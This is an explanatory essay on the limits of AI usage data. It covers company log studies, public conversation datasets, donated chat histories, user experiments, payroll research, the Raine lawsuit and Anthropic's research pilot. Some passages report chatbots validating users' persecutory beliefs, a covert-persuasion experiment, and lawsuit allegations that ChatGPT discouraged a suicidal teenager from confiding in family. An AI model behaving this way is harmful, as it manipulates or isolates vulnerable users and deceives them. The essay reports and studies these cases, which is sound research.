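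Severe ratings were rare. The most common, for distorted beliefs, applied to 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. In one group of these, Claude told users they were right about being watched or persecuted, and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one of the risks, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. A company whose customers are mostly programmers could therefore report a low overall rate even if its product was harming its few lonely users.

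Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user later believed or did. They did find some direct evidence, though. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way that appeared to conflict with their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude, then came back to say they regretted it. The researchers think these rates are underestimates, because someone who later realises that a chatbot misled them has little reason to go back and tell it.

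The decimals overstate how certain the ratings are. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every severe case as moderate would still pass that test.

The researchers also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations at the moderate or severe level than to the average conversation. This complicates the Microsoft result, because Tomlinson and colleagues took the match between thumbs-ups and completed tasks as a sign that both measured success. That may well be true when the task is a letter or a spreadsheet. But if a user wants to be told that his ex-wife is a narcissist, an assistant that tells him so has also completed his request. A pupil might likewise give the homework tutor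 a thumbs-up for an answer she should have worked out herself.

In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released two new models. Sharma and colleagues do not conclude that the models caused the increase. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more.

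### What the logs leave out

That uncertainty affects nearly everything a company might want to learn from its logs. A product's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and the logs contain only what happened. Of the 0.15% of ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning, some may have gotten worse because of ChatGPT, and others may be alive because of it. Many may have been in the same distress before they opened the app, and would otherwise have typed the same words into a search engine. OpenAI would see 0.15% in every case. A company can separate these possibilities by changing the product for a random group of users, but the studies above only describe use.

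The records also don't cover what users do after they close the app. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians while working on an update, and reported a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. That is good evidence that the replies improved, but chat logs would not reliably show whether more people called a helpline or told a friend.

Privacy rules can further limit what companies learn from this data. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so they could not tell whether someone who seemed a little too attached to Claude in one conversation had been returning every night for months. If each conversation were rated separately, Ibrahim and colleagues' hypothetical student with the AI companion might never receive a severe rating.

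Companies also lose sight of people who move to another product. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT use in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. The OpenAI researchers suggest that programmers had moved to coding tools that use the API and to agents such as OpenAI's own Codex, rather than lost interest in AI. OpenAI could check at least part of that explanation in its other records, but it could not follow someone who had gone to Anthropic. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues similarly warn that firms they count as non-adopters of ChatGPT Enterprise may be using another company's AI.

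Business use is another gap, though it has narrowed. The 2025 ChatGPT study excluded business, enterprise and education accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the consumer figures to September 2026, but the company says they still probably underrepresent business and technical uses. The study of 1,764 organisations shows that business contracts need not rule out all research, but it covers only ChatGPT Enterprise and leaves out API traffic. A homework tutor that runs on OpenAI's API would appear in neither set of figures, however many pupils used it. Microsoft's 2026 study omitted conversations covered by the company's rules for keeping European customers' data within the EU, so its results may not hold for European offices.

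### Asking workers instead

A chatbot's usage data contains no records of people who don't use it. This matters most for systemic questions, such as which jobs AI is changing. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. It showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI helped with. The tasks came from O*NET, a US government database of jobs.

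The survey found AI in most occupations, but usually among a minority of the people in them. No task had an adoption rate above 70%. The task itself explained only 11% of the variation in whether workers used AI for it. Adding the individual worker raised this to 44%, so some people use AI for much of their work while colleagues with the same duties hardly use it. Chat logs can't reveal this difference because those colleagues aren't in them.

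The survey and the logs also disagree about what workers use AI for. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, cite an earlier version of the survey paper, in which the top 5% of tasks made up 57% of use in chat data but only 19% in the survey. The correlation between the two kinds of data was below 0.4, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly and 0 that they had no linear relationship. The August 2026 version of the paper gives newer figures:

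| Source of data | Share of AI use in the ten largest of 332 tasks | Correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Worker survey | 22% | – |
| Anthropic | 46% | 0.34 |
| OpenAI | 53% | 0.11 |
| Microsoft | 61% | 0.10 |

The companies' data do not agree with one another either. The correlation between Anthropic's and Microsoft's figures was only 0.08.

Bick and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the way models sort conversations into tasks. In OpenAI's data, 15.1% of use was classified as "Edit written materials or documents", a task O*NET lists for jobs held by only 2.4% of workers. Far more people than that edit text at work, but O*NET counts a lawyer's edits to a contract, for example, as part of drafting legal documents. If the conversation doesn't show that the user is a lawyer, the model classifies the request as editing. One such catch-all task accounted for at least half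 of the total disagreement between the survey and each company's data, measured by squared differences, which give large gaps more weight.

The low correlations therefore make the chat data look worse than they are. When the researchers compared the ranking of tasks instead of their exact shares, the correlations with the survey rose to between 0.35 and 0.57. The survey could also record at most ten tasks per worker, and most workers never saw editing on their list, so its results were bound to look more evenly spread than the chat data. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by breaking O*NET's tasks into simpler activities. Among 13,275 AI applications from a public directory, 20 of these activities still accounted for more than 35% of the applications. This is a count of products, not use, but it suggests that some of the concentration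 in the chat data is real.

Another reason for the disagreement is that the survey counted tasks while the companies counted messages or conversations. Bick and colleagues express the number of chats about a task as a product of three things:

*chats = amount of the task in the economy × share of it for which workers use AI × chats needed each time*

If debugging a program takes ten messages and declining an invitation takes one, debugging will look ten times as popular in the logs, even if the two tasks are equally common and workers use AI equally often for both. A company's logs can still show that people send ChatGPT a lot of writing to improve, and earlier rounds of the survey also found that writing was the most common activity. But the company can't infer from message counts alone which occupations depend on AI.

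Even perfectly sorted conversations can have **selection bias**, which arises when the people or conversations in a study differ systematically from those the conclusion is about. Yin and Ogut measure it by dividing an occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment. Computing and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, a ratio of about nine. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations, a ratio of less than a tenth. Collecting more conversations from the same users would not change either ratio.

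Economists have used figures like these to estimate whether AI is reducing employment in the jobs most exposed to it. Yin and Ogut repeated one such analysis with 13.1 million US census survey records from 2015 to 2024, changing only the source of the chat data. The estimated fall in employment varied by a factor of 1.9. When they adjusted the data to match the workforce, the estimate based on Anthropic's data shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate based on data from Microsoft, whose users are more like the workforce, shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant.

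Yin and Ogut also replaced Anthropic's consumer data with data from its business API, and the estimated effect on employment changed from negative to positive. They attribute the change to the two sets of users having different occupations. The reweighting results are stronger evidence than this comparison, because the positive estimates were not statistically significant. API traffic can also include automated requests that no person typed, so the two datasets may differ in more than their users.

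These results weaken Weidinger and colleagues' claim that usage data puts a developer in a "key position" to study systemic impact. The data show in great detail how a company's current users work with AI, but not what happens to a clerk whose employer replaced her with a chatbot. She is no longer a user, and any of her old tasks that still appear in the logs are recorded as someone else's use.

Companies can fix some of this by finding out who their users are. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published in July 2026, linked messages from some US users to the occupations those users had reported. After setting aside generic work such as writing emails, it found that 43.5% of the remaining messages involved tasks normally associated with an occupation other than the user's. Without the reported occupations, a message from a marketing manager writing code would have looked like it came from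 a programmer.

### What platform operators add

A platform operator can compare usage across several of its products, which helps account for people who move between them. Google's first report of this kind drew on nearly 15 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, across its Gemini app, the AI Mode in its search engine, and the Gemini API. According to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*, Gemini activity appeared in 68% of the detailed occupations in the analysis. In the median occupation with any recorded use, however, it passed Google's threshold for only 21% of tasks. This resembles the wide but thin adoption in the worker survey, but Bick and colleagues could not compare the two datasets task by task because Google has not published its task-level data.

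Google's report still covers only Google's models. OpenRouter serves models from many competing laboratories, so its *State of AI* study could compare them, which no laboratory can do from its own logs. If the homework tutor's makers used OpenRouter and switched from an OpenAI model to one of Google's, OpenAI would see a customer leave and Google would see a new one, but OpenRouter would see the same tutor using a different model and could check whether pupils' sessions became longer or shorter after the change.

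This makes an operator's data valuable for studying which models people choose and how quickly they switch. The data are less reliable as a guide to AI use in general, because developers who use a service like OpenRouter have chosen it over a direct contract with one laboratory. Token counts add a further distortion because they give more weight to a companion app with hours of conversation than to a tutoring app that gives one good hint. Neither Google's study nor OpenRouter's measures how the users of different apps fare.

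## What outsiders learn without the companies' cooperation

Researchers without access to a company's records can still obtain real conversations. Some offer people a free chatbot and publish what they type, some collect conversations that users have posted online, and others ask users for their chat histories. These samples are usually smaller and less representative than a company's, but when researchers release the text, others can reread it and dispute the first interpretation. To measure effects, outsiders mostly have to run experiments or find records elsewhere, such as payrolls.

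### Conversations that anyone can read

The best-known public collection of chatbot conversations is WildChat, which OpenAI's researchers used to check their classifier. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, put a free version of ChatGPT on Hugging Face and asked users for permission to record and release what they wrote. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyses a version with 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A later release continues to July 2025. Zu (2026) had about 3.2 million conversations left after cleaning that release for *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*.

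Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that more than a third of some 500,000 English conversations in WildChat involved generating fiction, much of it fan fiction and erotica, and that a small number of very heavy users dominated. One person came back for hours and days to revise the same story about a time-travelling news editor, in more than 30 similar conversations. These findings show how some people use chatbots, but not that a third of all chatbot use is storytelling. WildChat's users went looking for a free chatbot on a site for programmers and did not mind strangers reading what they typed, whereas a pupil with the ordinary ChatGPT app has no reason to go there.

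Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make two other criticisms of WildChat in *SHARECHAT*. Its users all typed into the same plain text box, whereas people normally use a particular product with its own buttons, citations and search tools. WildChat's users also knew that they were being recorded, which may have changed what they wrote. ShareChat avoids both problems by using the links that chatbots create when a user chooses to share a conversation. The team searched the Internet Archive for these links and collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude.

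ShareChat's users were not writing for researchers, but they later chose which conversations to share. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. The lower rate may simply mean that people don't publish links to conversations in which they behaved badly, though Yan and colleagues count it in their collection's favour. Researchers also can't infer market share from the totals of 102,740 ChatGPT conversations and 946 Claude conversations, because those numbers depend on who shares links and which links the archive happened to save.

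ShareChat is better for studying the products themselves. Grok's answers contained 40,624 references to posts on X, the social network it is built into, and 12,507 to Wikipedia. A test that sent questions to the bare model through an API could miss this pattern, which matters to anyone studying where Grok's users get their news. The sample still has some influence on these counts, since people who share Grok conversations may ask about current events more than other users do.

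Collections of chatbot conversations are hard to compare. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines how users question a chatbot's answers, uses both WildChat and ShareChat. It restricts WildChat to American users but cannot do the same for ShareChat. The two collections also differ in how the conversations were gathered, which models people were using and how much of each reply was preserved. If users seem more sceptical in one collection, any of these differences could be the reason.

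Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, measured how much collections of chatbot conversations differ. They took seven collections, hid the chatbots' replies, deleted telltale marks such as privacy tags, and trained a classifier to guess which collection a conversation came from. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. They then matched subsets of three collections on their mix of topics, tasks, follow-ups and message lengths. Between any two of these subsets, the classifier still picked the right one 75% to 83% of the time, only three to six percentage points less than before matching.

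A researcher can't make an unusual sample representative just by adjusting its topics. We can't tell from the result which collection is closest to ordinary use, or whether the remaining differences would change the answer to a particular question. A classifier might be detecting a harmless difference, such as phrasing.

The AI Observatory is a public project that pools existing collections of conversations to give an independent picture of AI use. Guo reports in MIT Technology Review (*We still don't know how people are really using AI*) that researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions combined 24,521 conversations from seven datasets. About 5,000 people, all of whom consented to the collection, had these conversations with 52 models between 2023 and 2025. Pooling keeps one dataset's quirks from determining the whole result, but the average then depends on how many conversations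 each dataset contributed, and nobody chose those numbers to make the sample representative of the public.

The Observatory is also too small to detect the rare signs of distress that OpenAI looked for, because it has about five conversations per person, spread across 52 models.

The project is more useful as a check on the companies' methods. Anka Reuel, one of its leaders, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate" what companies publish. An outsider can't rerun Anthropic's analysis on Anthropic's conversations, but can apply the same definitions to public conversations and see what those definitions leave out. Anthropic's study of work, for instance, reasonably filtered out conversations unrelated to work, such as requests for bedtime stories. Readers who quote its percentages as shares of all AI use are mostly responsible for that mistake, although a company that publishes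 only the filtered figures makes it an easy one to make.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes the public collections as skewed towards casual use, and concedes that the laboratories' published analyses "often answer the lab's questions". Both points seem fair. The fiction in WildChat supports the first, although Anthropic benefits if people distrust the alternatives to its own data.

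A skewed sample can still measure change if the skew stays the same. Zu compared American users' WildChat conversations just before and just after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the US presidential election on 6 November 2024, using conversations in other countries as a check. Politics did not become much more common, but Americans' political messages became more emotional and more ideologically extreme, and more of them stated an opinion. Nothing comparable happened elsewhere. WildChat's users were unusual both before and after the announcement, so the skew cannot easily explain the change. However, a somewhat different set of Americans may have logged on once the result was known.

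Outsiders don't need access to conversations to count a chatbot's users. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses web traffic data to estimate monthly visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites from February 2024 to March 2026. Outsiders can use these estimates to compare the three competitors, but not to learn what visitors typed.

### Histories that users hand over

In **conversation donation**, users export their own chat histories and give them to researchers. ChatGPT has a built-in export feature, so researchers need the users' consent but not OpenAI's.

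Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their paper has the same main title as OpenAI's, *How People Use ChatGPT*. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online jobs, and paid them in line with the local minimum wage. A program on each participant's device removed names and contact details before the upload. The conversations date from December 2022 to February 2026, and the data include each person's stated age and gender. In their own reports, companies have often had to guess such details from users' names.

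The researchers first sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics to compare their results with the company's. Then they used software to group each country's conversations without a fixed list of topics. The resulting groups included translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, health in India and Brazil, and self-reflection in Brazil. OpenAI's "practical guidance" category does not separate questions about symptoms from questions about prayer. The outsiders' main contribution here was deciding to search country by country, because OpenAI could run the same search on vastly more people.

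Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. A study of only work conversations would therefore miss most of what these people do with ChatGPT. Work probably makes up a somewhat larger share of use in the general population, because Clickworker participants include many students and fewer people with salaried office jobs.

Donated histories also cover years of the same person's conversations. In all four countries, the share of conversations in which people mainly express themselves, without asking for information or a piece of work, grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found the increase within individual users too, so new users with different habits can't account for all of it. Sharma and colleagues could not see this kind of gradual change in single Claude transcripts.

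Two thirds of the donors were men, and in India and Pakistan more than three quarters were. The median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. All of them already did paid work online and were willing to sell their chat history, which someone with an embarrassing history might well refuse to do. People who reach AI through WhatsApp or a search engine are missing from the sample. Although the study was meant to complement OpenAI's own account, it relied on OpenAI's model and instructions to label topics. The researchers used GPT-5-mini for the labelling and checked the labels against human judgements.

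Studies of donated conversations can now use large samples. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, published in October 2026, draws on an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States who shared their ChatGPT conversations for a year. Its figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, three times as many as OpenAI sampled for its 2025 study. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations. The panel shows nothing like the one-third share of fiction found in WildChat, even allowing for the different ways of counting.

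In the same project, the share of conversations about health depends on the definition. The 10.2% covers conversations mainly about health and medicine. When a classifier was used to count any conversation about health, including emotional support, the share rose to 22%. Emotional support made up a fifth of those, or about 4% of all conversations. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's earlier figure of 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection, because the categories differ and OpenAI counted messages rather than conversations. But a newspaper could honestly report that health accounts for a tenth or a fifth of ChatGPT use, and more data wouldn't settle which is right.

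The Rutgers team also found that users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. Users who doubted an answer may have checked it elsewhere, such as on a newspaper's website, which neither donated logs nor the companies' own logs would record. The low figures therefore don't show that people believe whatever ChatGPT tells them about politics.

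Researchers know who the donors are, so they can fill some of the gap by asking them questions. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. The survey covered loneliness, life satisfaction, close friends and family, and how much people confided in the chatbot. Of those surveyed, 237 also donated chats, which totaled 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

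When asked for their main reason for using the chatbot, 11.8% of respondents chose companionship. When asked to describe their relationship with it in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". A language model classified at least one conversation as companionship for 92.9% of donors. These three numbers measure different things. The average donor gave about 20 sessions, so one such conversation could be a small part of a donor's use, and a romantic scene may belong to a story the user is writing rather than a relationship. A survey with only the first question would have missed a lot of emotional use, and a company with only the chats might have mistaken much of the fiction for attachment.

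People who used the chatbot mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, particularly if they used it intensively or confided in it a great deal. Heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being. Neither result shows that the chatbot changed anyone's well-being. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to come for companionship, so their unhappiness may have led them to the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues accounted for the size of people's social networks, but a survey at one point in time can't establish which came first.

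Only about one in five of those surveyed donated chats, and Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for who did. Such corrections rely on comparing donors with non-donors on the questions everyone answered. If lonely people were half as likely to donate, for example, researchers could give more weight to the lonely people who did. They can't correct for differences the survey didn't cover. Someone who refused because his chats were sexual may have given the same survey answers as someone who didn't want the trouble of uploading a file.

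The Rutgers and Stanford analyses cover only adults, so, like OpenAI's study, they exclude users such as the fourteen-year-old with the homework tutor.

### Experiments on users

Outsiders who can't change a company's product can still run experiments by deciding which of their own volunteers may use it. This avoids much of the argument about whether the AI use or the observed outcome came first.

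METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a trial of this type in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. A survey of these programmers would therefore have found a speedup instead of a slowdown. The coding tool's logs might have misled evaluators too, because they would have shown programmers using the tool heavily, returning to it and accepting a good deal of its code.

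The 19% slowdown came from sixteen programmers working with early-2025 tools on large codebases they had known for years. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, and in February 2026 it reported that returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the range of uncertainty included no effect. The new trial probably underestimated the benefit, because many participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and those were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. METR decided to redesign the trial. By November 2026 it was reporting that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but it is still a good reason not to rely on what users say about their own speed.

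The same thing could happen in schools. If pupils come to regard homework without AI as pointless, those who agree to join a trial's no-AI group will be unlike most pupils, and a study that would have been easy in 2023 may no longer work.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

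One possible explanation is that the subject seldom comes up. Only 3.9% of the conversations in Zu's collections and 7.8% of those in the Rutgers panel had any political content, so conversations about a given economic policy must be rarer still. If this explanation is right, the finding is reassuring about a chatbot with a hidden slant on one issue, but less so if the slant is on something people ask about every day, such as their health. The experiment also doesn't show whether any company's chatbot has such a slant. But it provides evidence on a question that a company would find awkward to study, since it would have to mislead its own customers.

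Experiments with volunteers have some general weaknesses. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials that followed chatbot users for three to twelve weeks and measured things such as loneliness, dependence and intimacy. Participants drop out, know that researchers are recording them, and talk to the chatbot on a schedule that someone else has set. People who agree to this may also differ from those who don't. The paper concludes that such trials can isolate a cause but may tell us less about natural use. A trial that ends after a month could miss a dependence that takes a year to develop, but researchers would find it hard to justify keeping people on a chatbot they suspect is harming them.

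### Young workers and the payroll records

These methods all miss people who are affected by AI but don't use it. A graduate who can't find a first job because employers now give junior work to a chatbot has no conversations to donate, and researchers can't randomly assign AI to half of the economy.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for such people in the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could plausibly do, and tracked employment by age. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew.

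The payroll records could not show how people were using AI, so the economists used aggregate estimates that Anthropic had published from its usage data. These covered how often people handed each type of task entirely to Claude and how often they worked through it with Claude's help. The fall in young people's employment was concentrated in occupations where people commonly handed over whole tasks. Neither ADP nor Anthropic could have found this from its own data alone. The economists did not need Anthropic's permission because the estimates were already public, but they had to accept the company's categories.

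Other economists soon disputed the explanation. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Both would hurt junior programmers at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and critics pointed out that job advertisements in exposed occupations had started to fall some months before its release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by comparing workers within the same firm at the same time, so a firm that was shrinking at every level would not produce their result. The pattern also remained when they left out technology firms. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a firm that is short of money may stop hiring juniors before it cuts other jobs.

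The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. Both findings could be true, although newspapers presented them as contradictory. Workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force, so a 13% fall among them could easily go unnoticed in a national total.

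The finding about automation looks less secure than the one about age. It depends on conversations with Claude, whose users are disproportionately programmers, and Yin and Ogut showed in their census analysis that employment estimates can change substantially when researchers switch from one company's chat data to another's. The age comparison does not depend on chat data in the same way. Neither finding draws on a record of which employers adopted AI and when, which would do more to settle the dispute than another year of payroll data. If young people's employment fell at firms that had bought AI tools but not at similar firms that hadn't, interest rates would be a much less convincing explanation.

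### The Raine chat logs

Court cases sometimes make a company's records public, so outsiders can read them. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that advised the family's lawyers, has described the filings. Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and came to treat it as a confidant over the following months. According to the filings, ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as he did, discouraged him from talking to his family, and kept the conversation going as the warning signs became clearer.

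OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its reply to the court, it argued that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

Months of one boy's conversations show how he came to confide in a chatbot he first used for homework help, which a million separately rated conversations might not show. The case also gives researchers patterns to look for in larger collections, such as a chatbot bringing up suicide more often than the user does or discouraging him from confiding in his parents. An evaluator of the homework tutor could start by looking for these patterns.

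Researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from the logs. Even if a hundred families came forward with similar records, a researcher trying to work out how dangerous ChatGPT is would also need to know how many teenagers had similar conversations and lived, how many of those got help because ChatGPT urged them to, and how many in the same distress never used it. Lawsuits won't supply these numbers, because the families of those teenagers have no reason to sue.

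One case also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. A court must decide that anyway, but it can use witnesses and the complete records. The public has only the excerpts that the two sides chose to quote, and the Center for Humane Technology knows about those months only because the user's family searched for the conversations after he died.

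## Studies that companies and outside researchers carry out together

A company can let outside researchers use its records to answer their own questions without handing the records over. Anthropic tried this with three research teams in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies on emotional use of ChatGPT, and Meta had earlier worked with academics to study the 2020 US election. All of these projects produced evidence that outsiders could hardly have gathered alone. But the company kept control of some steps in each project, and how far readers can trust the results depends on which steps it controlled.

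### Anthropic's pilot, step by step

Anthropic began working in February 2026 with METR, the non-profit that ran the programming trials, and two university groups, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) sets out how each study went from proposal to publication:

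1. Anthropic wrote the teams a guide to Anthropic Insights, its system for summarising conversations that nobody reads, and drew up an agreement with each team.
2. Each team proposed a study, including the exact questions it wanted Claude to answer about every conversation. Anthropic's researchers helped put these into a form the system could run.
3. The teams tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, and then revised them. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions.
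4. Anthropic ran each team's questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
5. The system sorted similar conversations into clusters and wrote a description of each. Anthropic's staff read every description, altered or removed some, and passed on the rest.
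6. The teams had about 60 days to analyse the results and write them up. Anthropic checked the drafts for accuracy and asked for some corrections to the way they described its system.

All the conversations came from consumer accounts, so business customers are missing here too. No outside researcher saw any of the conversations. The teams received counts, percentages and cluster descriptions, which Anthropic has since published, so anyone can redo the analysis from that stage on.

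Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) gave early results from all three teams on 26 August. The Stanford team has published its full paper. On 2 December, Anthropic's page still listed the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished, so for those two studies readers have only the published totals and a few sentences of summary by the company.

### Who controlled what

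Anthropic chose partners with expertise it lacked, but it also picked teams it already knew and trusted to cope with the problems of a first attempt. It paid for every run on Claude data and made the final decision on what to share. The contracts allowed it to review the teams' work only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, the company's confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the teams could publish whatever they found, including findings Anthropic would rather they didn't publish.

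These terms are good protection for a finding once a team has it. They don't cover the stage before, when Anthropic's staff went through the cluster descriptions and decided what the team would receive. The amounts they altered or removed were small:

| Team | Clusters altered or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

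Anthropic told the teams each time it withheld a description and gave a brief reason. By its account, it passed on the vast majority of descriptions of misuse and held back only those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. The Stanford paper instead reports that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations before sharing the data, because they did not comply with its usage policies. If the paper is right, its figures leave out known misuse, whereas on Anthropic's account they include most of it. Anyone using the published data to study misuse would need to know which account is correct.

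The Oxford figures also exclude one question because Anthropic removed all its results. The company strongly suspected that the question's wording had caused the system to produce misleading descriptions. That is believable, given how the system works, but neither Anthropic's staff nor the Oxford team could read the conversations to check. The appendix does not give the question, so readers can't tell whether it was badly worded or the results were unwelcome. Anthropic could have avoided this doubt by sharing the results with a warning or by running a corrected version of the question.

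### What the three teams found

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used Claude to sort the tasks that people brought to it into four tiers of stakes, based on how hard the result would be to undo, who would see it, and how much damage a mistake could do. Private notes would be "ephemeral", for example, and a contract with legal liability would be "high stakes". The top two tiers made up 56% of the total, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had suggested that people mostly give AI work they won't be held accountable for. Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes tasks, at about 24%.

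About 37% of all the conversations studied involved consequential tasks, but Anthropic's own summary put the share at "over half of Claude conversations". The summary relied on a figure of 56%, which leaves out the 34% of conversations that contained no task to rate, and 56% of the remaining 66% is about 37%. Another result supports this calculation. Using a separate question, the team found high-stakes tasks in 7.8% of the whole sample, which fits the 12% in the paper's top tier only if that 12% is also a share of the conversations with a task.

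The paper's figure for teaching has a similar problem. According to the abstract, Claude actively taught in 67% of conversations, but this percentage covers only the 175,000 conversations in which the user was trying to learn something. Claude taught in 117,544 of those, or 47% of the full sample. The study also doesn't measure whether anyone learned. Shao and colleagues advise people to question and adapt Claude's output partly because doing so "correlates with" greater learning gains, but they had only transcripts, and no exams like those the Carnegie Mellon students took.

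The comparisons within the sample are more useful. People used Claude's output without changes in 21% of ephemeral tasks but only 13% of high-stakes ones, and conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long. This suggests that people take more care when more depends on the answer. The researchers point out that the true share of unchanged output is probably lower in every tier, because users can edit a document after they leave the chat.

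About half of all conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. Most often both sides contributed, with the user asking for something vague and Claude guessing wrong. Users who challenged Claude's reasoning had the best results. Claude itself rated 81.5% of those conversations as productive, but it might rate an argument that way because the user eventually gave in.

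In the Oxford team's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed, and they became more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. Absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another in much the same way as in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

The link between Claude's warmth and users' moods is hard to interpret because either may have influenced the other. Claude also rated both sides of the conversation from the same transcript, so it may have partly inferred the user's good mood from its own friendly tone. The comparison with web browsing is the more interesting result because it has an external reference point, but without a write-up readers can't judge how close the resemblance is.

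METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) piloted a method for estimating how much time coding agents save, using one month of Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's own staff. Claude guessed how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared these guesses with how long the tasks took with different Claude models. The preliminary result is that newer models save considerably more time than older ones.

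METR tested Claude's guesses against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two correlated. The correlation is encouraging but doesn't establish the size of the saving. If Claude's guesses were all double the time a programmer would really take, they would correlate perfectly with the true times, but the speed-up would look twice as large as it was. A constant error like this would matter less when comparing one model with the next, and Anthropic chose a period that included a model release so that METR could make that comparison. The comparison could still be skewed if people gave the new model different work.

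METR's question overlapped with Anthropic's research. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Two teams studying similar data are a useful check on each other, particularly if they disagree. Anthropic put METR in touch with its economists and reports that this improved both teams' work. The contact presumably also made the two analyses less independent.

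### Questions whose answers nobody could check

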